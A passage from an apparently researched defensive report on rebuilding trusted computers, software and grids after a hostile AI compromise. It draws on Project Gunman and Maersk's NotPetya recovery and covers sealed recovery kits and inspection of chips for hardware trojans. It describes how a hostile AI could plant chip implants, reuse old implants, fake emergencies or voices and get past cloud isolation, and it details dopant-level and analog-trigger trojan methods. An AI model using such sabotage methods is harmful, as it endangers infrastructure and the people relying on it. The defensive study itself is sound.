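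Congress refused to pay for demolition. In 1991 the State Department proposed a cheaper compromise called the "top hat", which would put new secure floors on the old structure. Russia agreed in 1992 to let Americans build with American materials, and Congress approved the plan in October 1994. Firms with top-secret clearances then took the building down to its sixth-floor slab and added four floors and a penthouse, according to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *About the Embassy*. They refurbished the lower floors, which may still contain undiscovered devices.

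Diplomats could move in from 5 May 2000, almost 15 years after work had stopped. Nine of those years passed before Congress approved a plan, and demolition and construction took a little over three. The State Department first estimated that the whole complex, including housing, would cost $75–100 million, according to GAO's *Overseas Construction* (1987). Congress had appropriated $192 million by 1987 and later added $240 million for the secure floors. The total of $432 million was more than four times the top of the original estimate, without adjusting for inflation.

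### Which methods work at level 3

In Project Gunman, the Americans had an uncompromised supplier at home and little enough equipment to carry upstairs. Defenders have neither advantage in a level 3 compromise, which reaches the manufacturers. Their situation is more like that of the unfinished building, where the Americans could get a trustworthy structure only by changing the builders and the materials.

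Replacing equipment before inspecting it is still the right order, because replacement works even when inspection would have failed. The replacements must come from a better source than the originals, which at level 3 means equipment stored since before the attack or hardware simple enough to inspect. Both will be scarce. IBM could not fill an order for 250 typewriters in the time available, and if every hospital, bank and ministry needed new machines at once, most suspect machines would have to stay in use for years. The NSA reasonably started with the most sensitive offices, but this left seven implants behind, so defenders should treat any equipment they have not yet replaced as hostile and keep it away from the clean environment.

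Secrecy would be harder to keep than it was in Gunman. Gunman's planners briefed people in person and delivered the ambassador's note by hand, and defenders would have to work in much the same way while an AI might be reading their messages. They could hide which machine was going where and what its seals looked like, but not a national replacement programme, because the orders alone would reveal it and they would need to warn everyone else who used the same equipment. Even Gunman reached the television news eight months after the first discovery. By then the NSA had briefed so many people that the director of the CIA gave up looking for the source of the leak.

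Custody also works at level 3, but it can only preserve trust in a device, not create it. If a compromised factory puts an implant in a chip, a perfect seal only ensures that the chip arrives with the implant still in it. For the secure floors in Moscow, Americans controlled the design, materials and labour as well as the transport, and a level 3 recovery would need the same control over its first machines. Seals that people check by eye or with an optical microscope are especially useful here because checking them does not require a suspect computer. These seals do depend on trained users, though. In 1984 an NSA chemist visited a warship where the man in charge of the cipher keys praised the protective bags as good for storing fish bait and had taken all the keys out of their tamper-proof canister at once.

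Keeping the removed equipment may matter more at level 3 than it did in Moscow, because defenders will know less about what they face. They could examine a random sample instead of every machine. If one machine in seven held an implant, roughly the rate among the 44 typewriters, a sample of 20 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one implanted machine. If the rate were one in 1,000, the same chance would require a sample of about 3,000. In either case, the examiners must be able to recognise the implant.

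The NSA could find the implants because it had unaltered typewriters for comparison, and because the Soviets hid every implant in the same bar, although they produced five versions in eight years. Defenders would not have the second advantage against an AI that varied its implants from model to model. An implant built into a chip's circuits would also be far too small for the portable X-ray machine used at Fort Meade to detect. Finding it would require much finer imaging and a trustworthy design to compare with the image.

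## Choosing which computing functions to restore first

In Project Gunman, the NSA gave its few replacement typewriters to the most sensitive offices. After an attack by a hostile AI, trusted computers will be even scarcer, as will the people able to inspect them and the isolated rooms to run them in. Sensitivity alone is a poor basis for allocating these resources, because a sensitive machine may be useless until a less sensitive one is working, and staff can do some important jobs for weeks with paper and telephones.

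### A method for setting the order

Defenders should choose what to restore first from a list of functions, meaning jobs that somebody needs done, such as telling a repair crew which power line is live. If they start from a list of machines, they will tend to rebuild what they had before, including servers that nobody needs this month. They should keep the list of functions on paper, out of the intruder's reach.

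1. List the functions.
2. Record what each one depends on: other functions, electricity, network links, passwords, buildings and people.
3. Mark the functions that people can carry out by hand, with the number of staff this takes and how long they can keep it up.
4. Find circular dependencies. Cross off every function that needs nothing else on the list, then every function that needs only those already crossed off, and repeat. If some functions remain and none can go, at least two of them need each other. Break the circle with a temporary substitute for one of its links.
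5. Rank the rest by harm avoided per trusted machine. The harm avoided is the difference between doing the job by hand and doing it with the machines, so a function with a good manual fallback scores low however important it is.

If inspectors run out before machines do, defenders should divide by inspector-days instead.

### Maersk's recovery from NotPetya

The largest well-documented rebuild of a single company's computer systems followed the attack on the Danish shipping firm Maersk on 27 June 2017. NotPetya, malware that encrypted Windows computers and posed as ransomware, had arrived in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program. Steinberg, Stepan and Neary attribute the malware to Russia in *NotPetya* (2021). It spread through Maersk in seven minutes, and the company had to replace 49,000 computers and 3,500 of its 6,200 servers, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor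 Analysis Report* (2022).

The network failure also cut off staff's access to things they needed for the repair. The internet telephones and the gates and barriers at the Copenhagen office stopped working. NotPetya had not affected the storage systems that held the backups, but the index to those backups was on an infected server. Adam Banks, then the company's technology chief, sent his assistant to write phone numbers on paper, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk’s Former CISO* (2025). Employees organised much of the recovery through WhatsApp on their own phones.

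The worst circular dependency involved about 150 domain controllers, the servers that control who can use which system. Maersk had set them up to restore one another, assuming at least one would survive. NotPetya destroyed every one that was online. One controller survived because a power cut had disconnected it. Steinberg and colleagues write that it was in Ghana and that an employee carried it to Nigeria, where a colleague took it on to Britain. Maersk executives have said it was in Lagos.

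Rebuilding the directory of accounts from that copy took nine days. Andrew Powell, who became Maersk's security chief in 2018, said companies should aim for 24 hours because they can repair nothing else until the directory is restored, according to Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* (2019). Maersk could begin with one working controller. It restored the first one on a Surface Pro 4 tablet, according to *Why Active Directory phased recovery is the difference between hours and weeks*, a post by Quest, which sells recovery software.

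After an attack by a hostile AI, Maersk's surviving domain controller would be suspect. The infected update reached the company's Ukrainian office on 22 June, but NotPetya did not begin to spread until 27 June. Banks said the power cut lasted 48 hours, so the controller must have been connected for part of those five days, and it was safe only because the malware was still dormant. Domain controllers routinely copy changes from one another. If an AI had used those days to give itself administrator accounts, the surviving controller would have had them too, and restoring it would have let the AI back in. Defenders could still read such a machine in isolation to learn which accounts existed, compare it with offline copies, and give staff new credentials.

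Maersk restored its ports first, then its booking systems, and gave employees their personal computers back nearly two weeks after the attack. Within the ports, it prioritized refrigerated cargo because it spoils. This order roughly ranks functions by how much harm restoring them avoids, although Maersk had to restore the directory before any of them.

Accounts of how long Maersk's recovery took range from ten days to three months. Jim Snabe, the chairman, said that staff installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. *Delivering sustainable transformation*, by Deloitte, which helped with the recovery, gives five weeks. Steinberg and colleagues give nearly two months, and Banks gives three. The shorter figures probably measure the time to get a working network and the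 longer ones the time to restore all the company's functions, so planners should use the longer ones.

Even the fast part relied on outside help. Banks wanted to send the clean software to offices on USB sticks, but shops did not have enough of them. So Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte sent it over their own networks to their local offices, where staff copied it to sticks. In a level 2 compromise, those networks might be suspect too.

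Manual work kept most of Maersk's business going. Staff used paper records and took orders through WhatsApp and Gmail, and Snabe said shipping volume fell by 20 per cent. For four weeks, port authorities let Maersk move goods without customs clearance and file the documents later. In Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* (2019), Banks advises companies to keep the plan for working without computers separate from the plan for restoring them. Maersk had merged the two, and the merged plan didn't cover losing all technology. Maersk's customers and the port authorities mostly still had working computers, however, which a wider attack would take away.

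### Restarting a power grid

Electricity grids also have a circular dependency, because most power stations need electricity from the grid to start. In a black start, operators begin with a station that can start without the grid, such as a hydroelectric plant or one with a diesel generator. They send its power along a planned route to the next station, adding customers gradually so that supply matches demand. This creates several separate powered areas, called islands, which operators later connect.

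Spain and Portugal had to restart their grids after the blackout of 28 April 2025. Power failed at 12:33, and by 15:30 Spain had eight electrical islands running. Portugal's transmission grid was fully back at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00, less than 16 hours after the failure, according to Power Peak Digest. Some of the first attempts failed, and heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* notes that some black-start stations did not work. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the collapse to problems such as poor voltage control and generators disconnecting. The case is therefore good evidence that a black start can work, but only weak evidence about whether it would work with hostile software in the controls.

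FERC (2017), the federal regulator of America's bulk power grid, studied that harder case with the reliability body NERC by asking eight grid operators how they would restart the grid without the control-room computers that show grid conditions and operate switches remotely. All eight said they could still carry out their plans, though more slowly. Crews would go to substations to read voltages and work the switches, while power station staff watched the frequency on their own equipment. One operator had already sorted its substations into those it would staff round the clock, those crews would inspect on fixed routes, and those they would visit only when conditions required it.

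Nearly everything else then depends on voice communication. The operators expected public mobile networks to be overloaded and worried about satellite capacity, so most relied on their own radio systems. FERC recommended that companies rehearse with their backup equipment and give substations backup power that lasts longer than their batteries normally do. Its findings come from documents and discussions with volunteers, which are weaker evidence than an actual restart.

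If a generator lost its digital controls, the operators could use another generator or another island. This works if failures are independent, but an AI with an implant for a common model of generator controller could disable many generators at once, much as NotPetya destroyed the domain controllers that were supposed to restore one another.

The operators said that if a cyberattack had disabled the control room and nobody knew whether the cause was fixed, they might keep the islands apart so that a second failure would black out only one. Defenders can likewise keep recovered groups of computers apart, accepting some inconvenience, until they understand how the intruder got in.

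### An electricity operator with 30 trusted machines

Suppose a regional electricity operator has lost its grid and its computers, and has 30 trusted machines for the first week. Ten functions need machines, and running all ten would take 52. Every number in this example is invented. One point of harm is 1,000 households without power for a day, or anything the operator's staff judge equally bad.

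| Function | Machines | Needs | Fallback by hand | Points avoided in week 1 | Points per machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio to field crews | 3 | Mains power at the masts | A few satellite phones | 240 | 80 |
| Black-start station controls | 4 | Radio | Slow manual start | 240 | 60 |
| Checks on protective relays, which cut off faulty lines | 4 | Nothing else listed | Run lines with unchecked settings | 120 | 30 |
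| Staff logins | 3 | Workshop | Passwords on paper | 0 | 0 |
| Control-room monitoring | 8 | Staff logins | Crews report readings by radio | 176 | 22 |
| Remote switching | 6 | Monitoring | Crews drive to substations | 48 | 8 |
| Outage and priority list | 2 | Staff logins | Wall map and cards | 10 | 5 |
| Energy trading | 6 | Monitoring | Suspend the market and settle later | 12 | 2 |
| Billing | 10 | Staff logins | Send bills later | 5 | 0.5 |
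| Workshop that builds and inspects machines | 6 | Staff logins | None | 0 | 0 |

Crossing off functions in step 4 reveals two circular dependencies. The black start needs radio, but the radio masts need mains power, so the operator runs the masts on diesel generators at each site. The workshop has to install the staff login system, but it needs logins itself, so staff install the first login server by hand from a disc.

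Ranking by the last column would put staff logins at the bottom, since they avoid no harm by themselves. But monitoring cannot run without them, so the operator has to score the two together, which gives 176 points for 11 machines, or 16 per machine. The pair comes after radio, the black-start controls and the relay checks. If the estimate for monitoring were double the true value, the pair would score 8 per machine, the same as remote switching, but would still have to be restored before switching, which depends on it.

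These five functions use 22 machines and avoid 776 points of harm. The operator could use the remaining eight machines to run remote switching and the outage list, which would raise the harm avoided to 834 points. That would leave no machines for the workshop, and the operator might still have only 30 trusted machines a month later.

### Machines that produce more trusted machines

Build servers, chip programmers and inspection tools have a special claim because they increase the supply. Suppose that a workshop takes k machines from a use in which each would avoid h points a week. It produces r extra trusted machines a week, available from the second week, and each of those avoids v points a week. After T weeks, the workshop has cost khT points and its output has avoided rvT(T − 1)/2. The two are equal when

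T = 1 + 2kh/(rv).

In the example, the workshop would take six machines from remote switching, where each avoids 8 points a week. If it produces three machines a week, and each of those also avoids 8 points a week at the operator or a neighbouring waterworks, it makes up the loss after five weeks. If the six machines came from a hospital where each avoided 80 points a week, and the new machines still avoided 8, making up the loss would take 41 weeks.

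The formula probably favours workshops too much. It counts harm in the tenth week the same as harm in the first, although later benefits cannot make up for earlier deaths. It also treats future output as certain and keeps v constant, even though the most valuable uses will get machines first. The people running a workshop may also overestimate its future output.

Hospitals and waterworks should therefore come first, but only for functions that have no safe fallback, such as controlling the dose of a chemical in drinking water. A workshop should outrank a hospital's billing system. In the example it should also outrank remote switching, because Maersk needed far more than five weeks to recover fully from a simpler attack. The operator gives the workshop six machines, keeps two as spares and leaves the outage list on cards. The operator thereby loses 58 of the 834 points available in the first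 week, about 7 per cent.

A workshop also needs the best-inspected machines, because an implant there can get into everything the workshop produces. If defenders cannot yet trust its output, they should postpone restoring the workshop, since each extra machine it produced would do more harm than good.

### How the order goes wrong

The most common mistake is likely to be overlooking a dependency, such as Maersk's backup index. Trusted machines then stand idle while staff wait for something that nobody wrote down. A rehearsal in which one office switches everything off for a day and tries to do its work can reveal the problem sooner. Black starts also need to be rehearsed. Digital Substation calls for mandatory tests every three years, or after major changes to voltage-control or protection equipment. A manual procedure that nobody has tried should not count as a fallback in step 3.

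Manual work can also become harder to sustain. Crews tire, substation batteries run down, and paper records pile up until someone ships the wrong container or switches off the wrong power line. Growing backlogs and rising error counts are warning signs. Defenders should rank the functions again at least once a week, because one that could wait in the first week may be urgent by the third.

Departments will tend to exaggerate the harm they would suffer, since a higher score gets them machines. One sign is that their claims add up to an impossible total, such as more households losing power than the region has. Someone with no function of their own on the list should set the scores, then compare last week's estimates with what happened to the functions that had to wait.

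People under pressure may connect a trusted machine to a suspect one to get its data. Defenders then have to treat the trusted machine as suspect and rebuild it. A rising number of machines going back for rebuilding therefore shows that defenders did not account for the need for old data when they set the restoration order.

A hostile AI could also manipulate the ranking. It might invent emergencies to draw inspectors away, or attack whatever ranks highest. Defenders should be suspicious of urgent requests that arrive only by computer or telephone, since an AI can imitate a voice. They should send a person to look before changing the order.

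## Known-good software and hardware stored before the attack

The most direct source of the electricity operator's 30 trusted machines is equipment and software that people stored before the attack.

### The argument from dates

If a disc has been sealed in an envelope since 2019, it contains no implants from an AI first trained in 2026, because the AI had no opportunity to write to it, however skilled it is. This conclusion does not require searching the disc, so the limits on searching do not apply. The argument also works against a level 3 compromise, because an AI that steals a chipmaker's signing keys cannot use them to alter a chip that is already in a box.

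The argument has three premises:

1. The object was in its present state by the claimed date.
2. Nobody has altered or swapped it since.
3. Neither the AI nor any earlier system whose work it could use was able to act before that date.

Defenders are most likely to get the third premise wrong. A hostile AI could take over old implants, much as OpenAI's agents reused the forging code that earlier agents had left behind. The cut-off date should therefore be well before the earliest sign of the intruder, and preferably before any AI could write an implant. However, each year the date is moved back means another year of missing security fixes and hardware support.

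Hardware and software made before the attack may still contain implants put there by people. The typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow were bugged years before any AI could write an implant. Old software also contains accidental flaws, and an AI could exploit an implant or a flaw if it could send data to the machine.

### What evidence of a date is worth

A file's date is almost useless as evidence of when the file was written, because the computer that wrote the file supplied the date, and anyone can change a computer's clock. A digital signature is no better once an intruder has stolen the private key, because the intruder can backdate new signatures.

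Write-once media, such as recordable optical discs, give better evidence that stored data is unchanged. The laser makes permanent marks, so an intruder cannot quietly erase the disc and write something else. But a forger can burn a new disc with false dates, copy the label and swap the two. The drive could also return altered data, so defenders should compare the results from two drives with unrelated firmware.

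Seals make stored items harder to swap, but only if the examiner has a separate record of what each seal looked like. A forger who can edit that record needs only a plausible copy of the seal. Defenders should therefore keep the record on paper, with printed photographs, and give it to someone who does not hold the sealed object. An AI would need human helpers or a robot at every storage site to defeat the seals.

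For software, the best evidence is a printed hash that many people hold. In 1995 the company Surety began publishing hashes in the *New York Times*, and anyone with an old copy of the newspaper can still check them. A match shows that the file existed when the paper went to press and has not changed since, even if it was stored on a suspect server. To fake this evidence, an intruder would have to find a different file with the same hash or replace the newspaper in every library. A scan on a website is much weaker evidence, because the intruder may control the site or the reader's screen.

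A single printed hash can be used to check a whole collection. *Software Heritage* (Zacchiroli, 2026) describes how an archive of source code links its contents in a Merkle DAG. The archive identifies each file by a hash of its contents, each directory by a hash of the identifiers inside it, and so on up to a snapshot of the whole project. Changing one character in a file changes every identifier above it, so someone who wrote down a snapshot's 40-character identifier in 2019 could use it to check the entire project and its history.

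Those identifiers use SHA-1, an older hash function with a known weakness. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, but they had to design both files together. To replace old software undetected, an AI would have to match the hash of an existing file, and nobody has published a practical way to do that. An AI that was good at mathematics might find one, so defenders should also print a SHA-256 hash.

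### Archives that already exist

Several organisations already store old software or data, though none of them designed its archive for recovery from a hostile AI.

| Archive | Contents and form | Size and date | Likely retrieval time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Arctic Code Vault | Source code on photographic film | 21 terabytes, from 2 February 2020 | Hours to several days for a request; 10 days to read everything on one reader |
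| Software Heritage | Source code with its history, online | 27 billion files and about 2 petabytes, January 2026 | Varies for one project; about 19 days for everything at 10 gigabits a second |
| NIST's software library | Hashes online; original discs in a locker | More than 1 billion hash records, March 2022 | A large download for the hashes; NIST does not lend the originals |
| Debian snapshots | Ready-to-run programs and source code, online | 172 terabytes in October 2024, covering March 2005 onwards | About 45 minutes for one snapshot at 1 gigabit a second |
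| Sheltered Harbor | Customer account data in banks' encrypted vaults | About 72 per cent of US deposit accounts, June 2025 | Depends on each bank's restoration system |

The Arctic vault has the best evidence of when its contents were stored. GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, copied its active public projects to film, which an intruder cannot rewrite over a network. Its partners placed the reels in a disused coal mine in Svalbard on 8 July 2020, according to GitHub (2020). However, the snapshot contains only the latest version of each project, and for all but the most popular projects it leaves out binaries (machine-code and other non-text files) larger than 100 kilobytes, according to GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault*. TechRadar's *A video of GitHub's extraordinary deep freeze archiving project has emerged* lists the source code of the Linux kernel among the contents, but defenders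 should not expect to find a full set of ready-to-run compilers.

Defenders would also need a way to read the film. Piql, which makes the film and its reader, gives the reader's top speed as 24 megabytes a second, at which an average reel takes about 80 minutes. The reader weighs 200 kilograms. It contains a Windows computer, so it would be suspect too unless someone had stored it with the film. According to Blocks and Files, customers request files through a website hosted on Microsoft's cloud, and staff fetch the reel by hand. After a wide attack, defenders might have to travel to Svalbard or try the libraries in Oxford, Alexandria and Stanford, which GitHub's *Our Approach* lists as holding smaller sets of reels.

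Software Heritage, a non-profit archive, is easier to reach and much larger. Software Heritage (2026) reports that it covers 421 million projects and has opened a mirror in Greece. Its public service limits the rate of requests and must assemble each project from separately stored files before anyone can download it. The archive also adds more than one project a second, so defenders would have to select versions with evidence dating from before their cut-off.

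Debian's snapshots are more useful for getting a computer running, because they include programs that are ready to run. Debian, a free operating system based on Linux, has usually recorded the state of its main archive about every six hours, though failed imports left a gap of several days in September 2019. Its installer rejects many release lists older than about 12 days, to stop an attacker from passing off old, vulnerable programs as current ones, so defenders have to turn that check off to use older snapshots. In August 2025 Christof Warlich reported that some of the dated release and signature files downloaded only sporadically (see the reply on a Debian mailing list, Holger 2025). Without those files, the installer cannot check the programs' signatures.

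NIST, the American standards agency, stores its software most carefully. It buys most of it on physical media, keeps the originals under evidence-locker conditions and publishes their hashes so that police can skip ordinary files on seized computers. NIST's *NSRL Frequently Asked Questions* stresses that the files are "known", not "known good", and the collection includes hacking tools. A match shows only that a file came from a published product. The agency now distributes the hashes from Amazon's cloud and stopped accepting new DVD subscriptions in March 2018. A police laboratory that kept its old discs may therefore have hashes with a more reliable date than those in a list downloaded after an attack. For copies of the software itself, NIST suggests swap meets and used bookshops, but a dealer can easily open a box and shrink-wrap it again.

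Sheltered Harbor protects data, and old copies of data are much less useful than old copies of software. American financial firms founded it after exercises that simulated the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which took 27 days to restore basic operations, according to Sheltered Harbor's *Norges Overview Deck* (2025). Participating banks copy customer account data every night, in a standard format, to a vault separate from their own systems and backups. American Banker's *A Customer Data Bunker that Could Survive Catastrophe* describes how people could truck a vault to another bank and load the accounts there. But a list of balances from 2020 would be useless to customers, and last night's list may include changes the AI made. A bank would need to keep a long series of nightly copies so that staff could look for the point where the records stopped agreeing with other evidence.

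### What a recovery kit should contain

A recovery kit should let people go from a sealed box to a working build machine without downloading anything.

| Item | What to store |
|---|---|
| Source code | One complete dated snapshot of an operating system, with the source of its firmware and build tools |
| Compilers | Ready-to-run copies for every type of processor in the kit |
| Binary seed | A printout of the small piece of machine code from which defenders can rebuild the compilers |
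| Build instructions | Every command on paper, in order, with the expected hash after each stage |
| Hardware design files | Circuit diagrams, board layouts and parts lists for a simple computer |
| Spare computers | At least three, from two manufacturers, with screens, keyboards and power supplies |
| Chip programmers | Two devices that write firmware directly to a chip, with cables, clips and firmware files |
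| Media readers | Two drives of different makes for each kind of disc or disk |
| Public-key fingerprints | Printed hashes of the keys that signed the stored software |

The software takes up little space. *Verification Builds and Snapshots For Debian* (Cascadian, 2023) puts a Debian snapshot for ordinary PC processors, including source code, at under 330 gigabytes, which would fit on four 100-gigabyte optical discs. A university could afford to store far more. *Apt archive mirrors in Git-LFS* (Josefsson) prices 36 large disks, which could hold two copies of everything in Debian's snapshot archive, at about $18,000.

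Paper suits small items such as the instructions, hashes and binary seed. *Archiving data on paper* (Cook, 2024) reports that one programmer's printouts were perfectly readable after about 30 years. He was sure his floppy disks of about the same age were not, though he had not tried them. Tools such as the one described in LinuxLinks' *qr-backup* print files as QR codes, with written instructions for recovering them. One QR code holds at most about three kilobytes, so a whole Debian snapshot would need more than 100 million codes.

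The computers should be stored new, with their delivery records. A second-hand machine may have spent years on the internet, where an intruder could have rewritten its firmware, so the machine's age is no evidence that its software is unaltered.

### Why kits fail

Storage media decay. GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* puts the lifespan of CD-ROMs at a few decades and that of backup tapes at a nominal 30 years. Flash memory can lose data after a few years without power, so USB sticks are a poor choice for the only copy. Debian's *Older News* reports that, after disk failures at Debian's snapshot service, its maintainers wrote a program to check the health of the stored files. Owners of a kit can check their files by recomputing the hashes every year on a disconnected machine.

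A readable kit may still be incomplete. An operating system from 2020 has no drivers for a disk controller designed in 2024, so it may not start on a newer computer. Software and spare machines should therefore be of similar age, and staff should test them together before storing them. Cascadian's Debian mirror initially lacked installer images, according to a message on the Reproducible Builds mailing list. It had the packages for rebuilding programs but not the usual means of installing the system on a blank computer.

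An undamaged encrypted store is useless if its keys are lost. In one Sheltered Harbor product, the keys never leave a key-management server, according to Veritas (2023). A bank that lost that server and all copies of it could not decrypt the data in its vault.

The intruder may also be able to reach the stored copies. Veritas' *Sheltered Harbor* advertises a cloud vault with "virtual air-gapped isolation", meaning that software and accounts keep the vault separate. That may stop ordinary ransomware, but an AI that controls the cloud provider could get past these controls. A disc in a cupboard is safer because a person has to fetch it.

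A rehearsal can fix most of these problems, but opening a sealed kit destroys some of the evidence that makes it valuable. Owners can avoid this by making ten identical kits and opening one at random each year. People who did not pack the kit should try to produce a working build machine from it, in a room without phones or a network. They should record how long it takes and whether the hashes match the printed list. *Building live images from snapshot.d.o* (Clobus, 2026) describes a useful smaller test, in which Clobus built the same Debian image twice, once from the current archive and once from a dated snapshot, and used a program to list any differences.

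### Old software and known flaws

The main objection to old software is that a capable AI will know how to break into it. A kit sealed in February 2020 has no fixes for flaws found since. A report quoted in Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* projects more than 60,000 newly reported flaws in 2026, nearly ten times the number a decade earlier. Most of them affect software that would not be in the kit, and some are in code written after 2020, but enough would remain to make an old server unsafe on any network the AI could reach.

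However, an attacker can exploit a flaw only by getting data to the vulnerable program. A machine with no network connection can run old software and build newer software in this way:

1. Staff remove the network and radio hardware from a stored computer and start it from the kit's disc.
2. They check the old source code against the printed hashes and build the old tools.
3. They bring in newer source code on write-once discs.
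4. They build newer compilers in stages, then use them to build a current operating system.
5. They repeat the work on a computer from the other manufacturer and compare the results. A difference means that staff must investigate before using either copy.
6. They carry the finished software to new machines on fresh discs, and no disc that has been in a suspect machine comes back.

The fourth step can be slow. Developers normally build each version of the Rust compiler with the one before it, and a new version comes out every six weeks. Getting from a February 2020 compiler to an October 2026 one this way would take more than 50 builds.

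The third step is the most dangerous, because the newer source code was written after the cut-off. It might contain an implant, or a file designed to exploit an old flaw in the compiler or the unpacking program, which could compromise the build machine even if it has no network connection. Staff can reduce the risk by bringing in changes as plain text, in pieces short enough for people to read, and by starting with the few programs that will handle network traffic. Jobs that need no network, such as checking the settings of a protective relay, can often use the old software unchanged.

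The older the kit, the more changes its owner has to review. An owner who seals a new kit every year can use the latest one from before the cut-off and review only the changes made since.

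## Computers whose hardware can be inspected

A sealed kit holds a fixed number of computers, and some will break. Replacements need chips from factories that the intruder may control in a level 3 compromise, so defenders then need evidence about the chips themselves. Ordinary processors are hard to check because their makers keep the designs secret and the transistors are too small to see with an optical microscope. Some much slower computers are easier to check because people can read their designs and compare at least part of the finished hardware against those designs.

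### How an intruder can alter a chip

Engineers describe a chip in a language that resembles program source code. Software turns the description into logic gates, small circuits that each compute something simple, such as whether two inputs are both 1. It picks the gates from a library of predesigned circuits called standard cells, then places them and connects them with wires. The resulting layout file contains the exact shapes in every layer of the chip. The factory makes stencils, called masks, from those shapes and uses them to print the layers onto silicon.

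Researchers call an implant in a chip a hardware trojan. At the design stage, it can be a few extra lines in the chip's description. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) mentions an earlier demonstration of this kind, in which one specially made network packet gave an attacker complete control of a processor. Reviewers may find such an addition by reading the description, but they can't find a change made at the factory this way, because it never appears in the design.

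In 2013, Becker and colleagues showed that a factory can change what a logic gate does without moving any wires. Transistors depend on impurities, called dopants, that the manufacturer adds to parts of the silicon. One kind gives the silicon extra electrons and the other leaves it short of them. In an inverter, the simplest gate, one transistor connects the output to the power supply when the input is 0, and another connects it to ground when the input is 1. The researchers replaced one kind of dopant with the other in parts of both transistors. The first transistor then connected the output to the supply permanently and the second could no longer connect it to ground, so the gate's output was always 1.

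The researchers applied the method to a design based on the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which programs use to make secret keys. The generator holds 256 bits of changing internal state and encrypts part of it to produce each 128-bit number. If the implant fixes enough of those bits at values the attacker knows, the number of possible outputs falls from 2^128 to 2^n, where the attacker chooses n. With n = 32, an ordinary computer can try all 4.3 billion or so possibilities. The encryption still scrambles the output, so the numbers look random, and they passed both the generator's built-in self-test and a standard set of NIST randomness tests.

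Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) had a sabotaged processor manufactured for *A2*. Processors store a privilege bit, which determines whether the running program has full control of the machine. The team added a tiny circuit that draws a little charge from a nearby wire each time the wire switches and stores it in a capacitor. Ordinary software rarely switches that wire, so the charge leaks away. An attacker's program switches the wire rapidly enough to fill the capacitor, and the circuit then sets the privilege bit.

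The charge moves in two steps. A small capacitor C₁ fills to the supply voltage V, then shares its charge with the main capacitor C₂, which is at voltage v. Each switch of the wire therefore raises v by

Δv = C₁(V − v) / (C₁ + C₂).

If C₂ is nine times as large as C₁, each switch closes a tenth of the remaining gap between v and the supply voltage. Without leakage, v would pass half the supply voltage after seven switches, since 1 − 0.9^7 is about 0.52. The manufactured triggers needed between 7 and 14 switches on average, depending on the version and the speed of switching. Yang and colleagues also designed a counter that does the same job with ordinary gates, but it needed 91 cells, while their trigger can be as small as one cell.

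### Why testing the outputs does not find an implant

A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10^22 years. Manufacturers therefore use a much smaller set of tests, chosen to reveal defects in the gates they know about. An implant is not in the design, so the set includes no test meant to detect it.

Even trying every input would not be enough to find the A2 implant, which responds to a rapid series of events and resets itself within microseconds. Yang and colleagues ran five standard programs on their processor at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C, and none triggered the implant. Their attack program worked at every temperature on all ten chips they tested. Measuring power consumption would not have revealed the implant either. The processor drew 16 to 24 milliwatts while running the standard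 programs, with variations of up to 3 microwatts, and the trigger used half a microwatt or less in the team's simulations.

Tests that compare a suspect chip's power use or timing with a clean chip's require a clean chip, which defenders may not have at level 3. Built-in self-tests have another weakness, because the factory can alter the testing circuit too.

All of this evidence comes from laboratories. Becker and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had reported a hardware trojan in practice, although the work on A2 suggests that ordinary testing would probably miss one.

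### Comparing a chip with its layout file

Inspectors can look for added or changed circuits with a scanning electron microscope, which shows details too small for an optical microscope. They remove the chip from its package, grind and etch it until the lowest layers are exposed, take thousands of pictures, and compare each cell with the layout file.

Endres Puschner and colleagues tested the method on chips made with four process sizes, measured in nanometres (nm), where a smaller size means a newer process with smaller features. They could not add implants to finished chips, so they altered the layout files and had colleagues search for the differences without knowing what or where they were. The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes and raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023).

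Twenty-four of the changes replaced one standard cell with another. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) list the results for these changes separately and compare them with those of their own method, which found all 24.

| Process | Replaced cells found in 2023 | Missed in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | False alarms with the 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
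| 90 nm | 6 | 0 | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 0 | 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 0 | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 | 3 | 343 | 91 |

False alarms are tolerable because a person can check a few hundred cells in a day or two. Missed replacements matter more, and the perfect score in 2026 gives too favourable an impression because Puschner's team did not choose replacements that looked like the originals, as a capable adversary would. Dorschel and colleagues compared cells by the positions of their vias, the vertical connections that appear as bright spots in the pictures. In the 28 nm library, they found five pairs of cells with different functions but identical via patterns. The 90 and 40 nm libraries had one such pair each, and the closest pair at 65 nm was nearly identical.

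Most of these pairs are opposites, such as a gate that passes its input on and one that reverses it. If the patterns are identical, sharper images would not tell them apart. To show the danger, the researchers edited the layout of a small open processor called Ibex. Swapping two cells at 28 nm, or three at 65 nm, made it treat every program as fully privileged. They did not manufacture the altered chips. A tester would notice an implant this crude as soon as they tried something the processor should forbid, and a version activated by a trigger would need more swaps.

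Designers can avoid the problem by leaving out any cell that has a lookalike. Dorschel and colleagues redid the 28 nm design without the nine kinds of cell that have one, and its area grew by only 0.013 per cent. The factory could still substitute one of the forbidden cells, but that cell would no longer look like any cell in the design. Defenders should insist on this rule when they order new chips, though it does not help with chips they already own.

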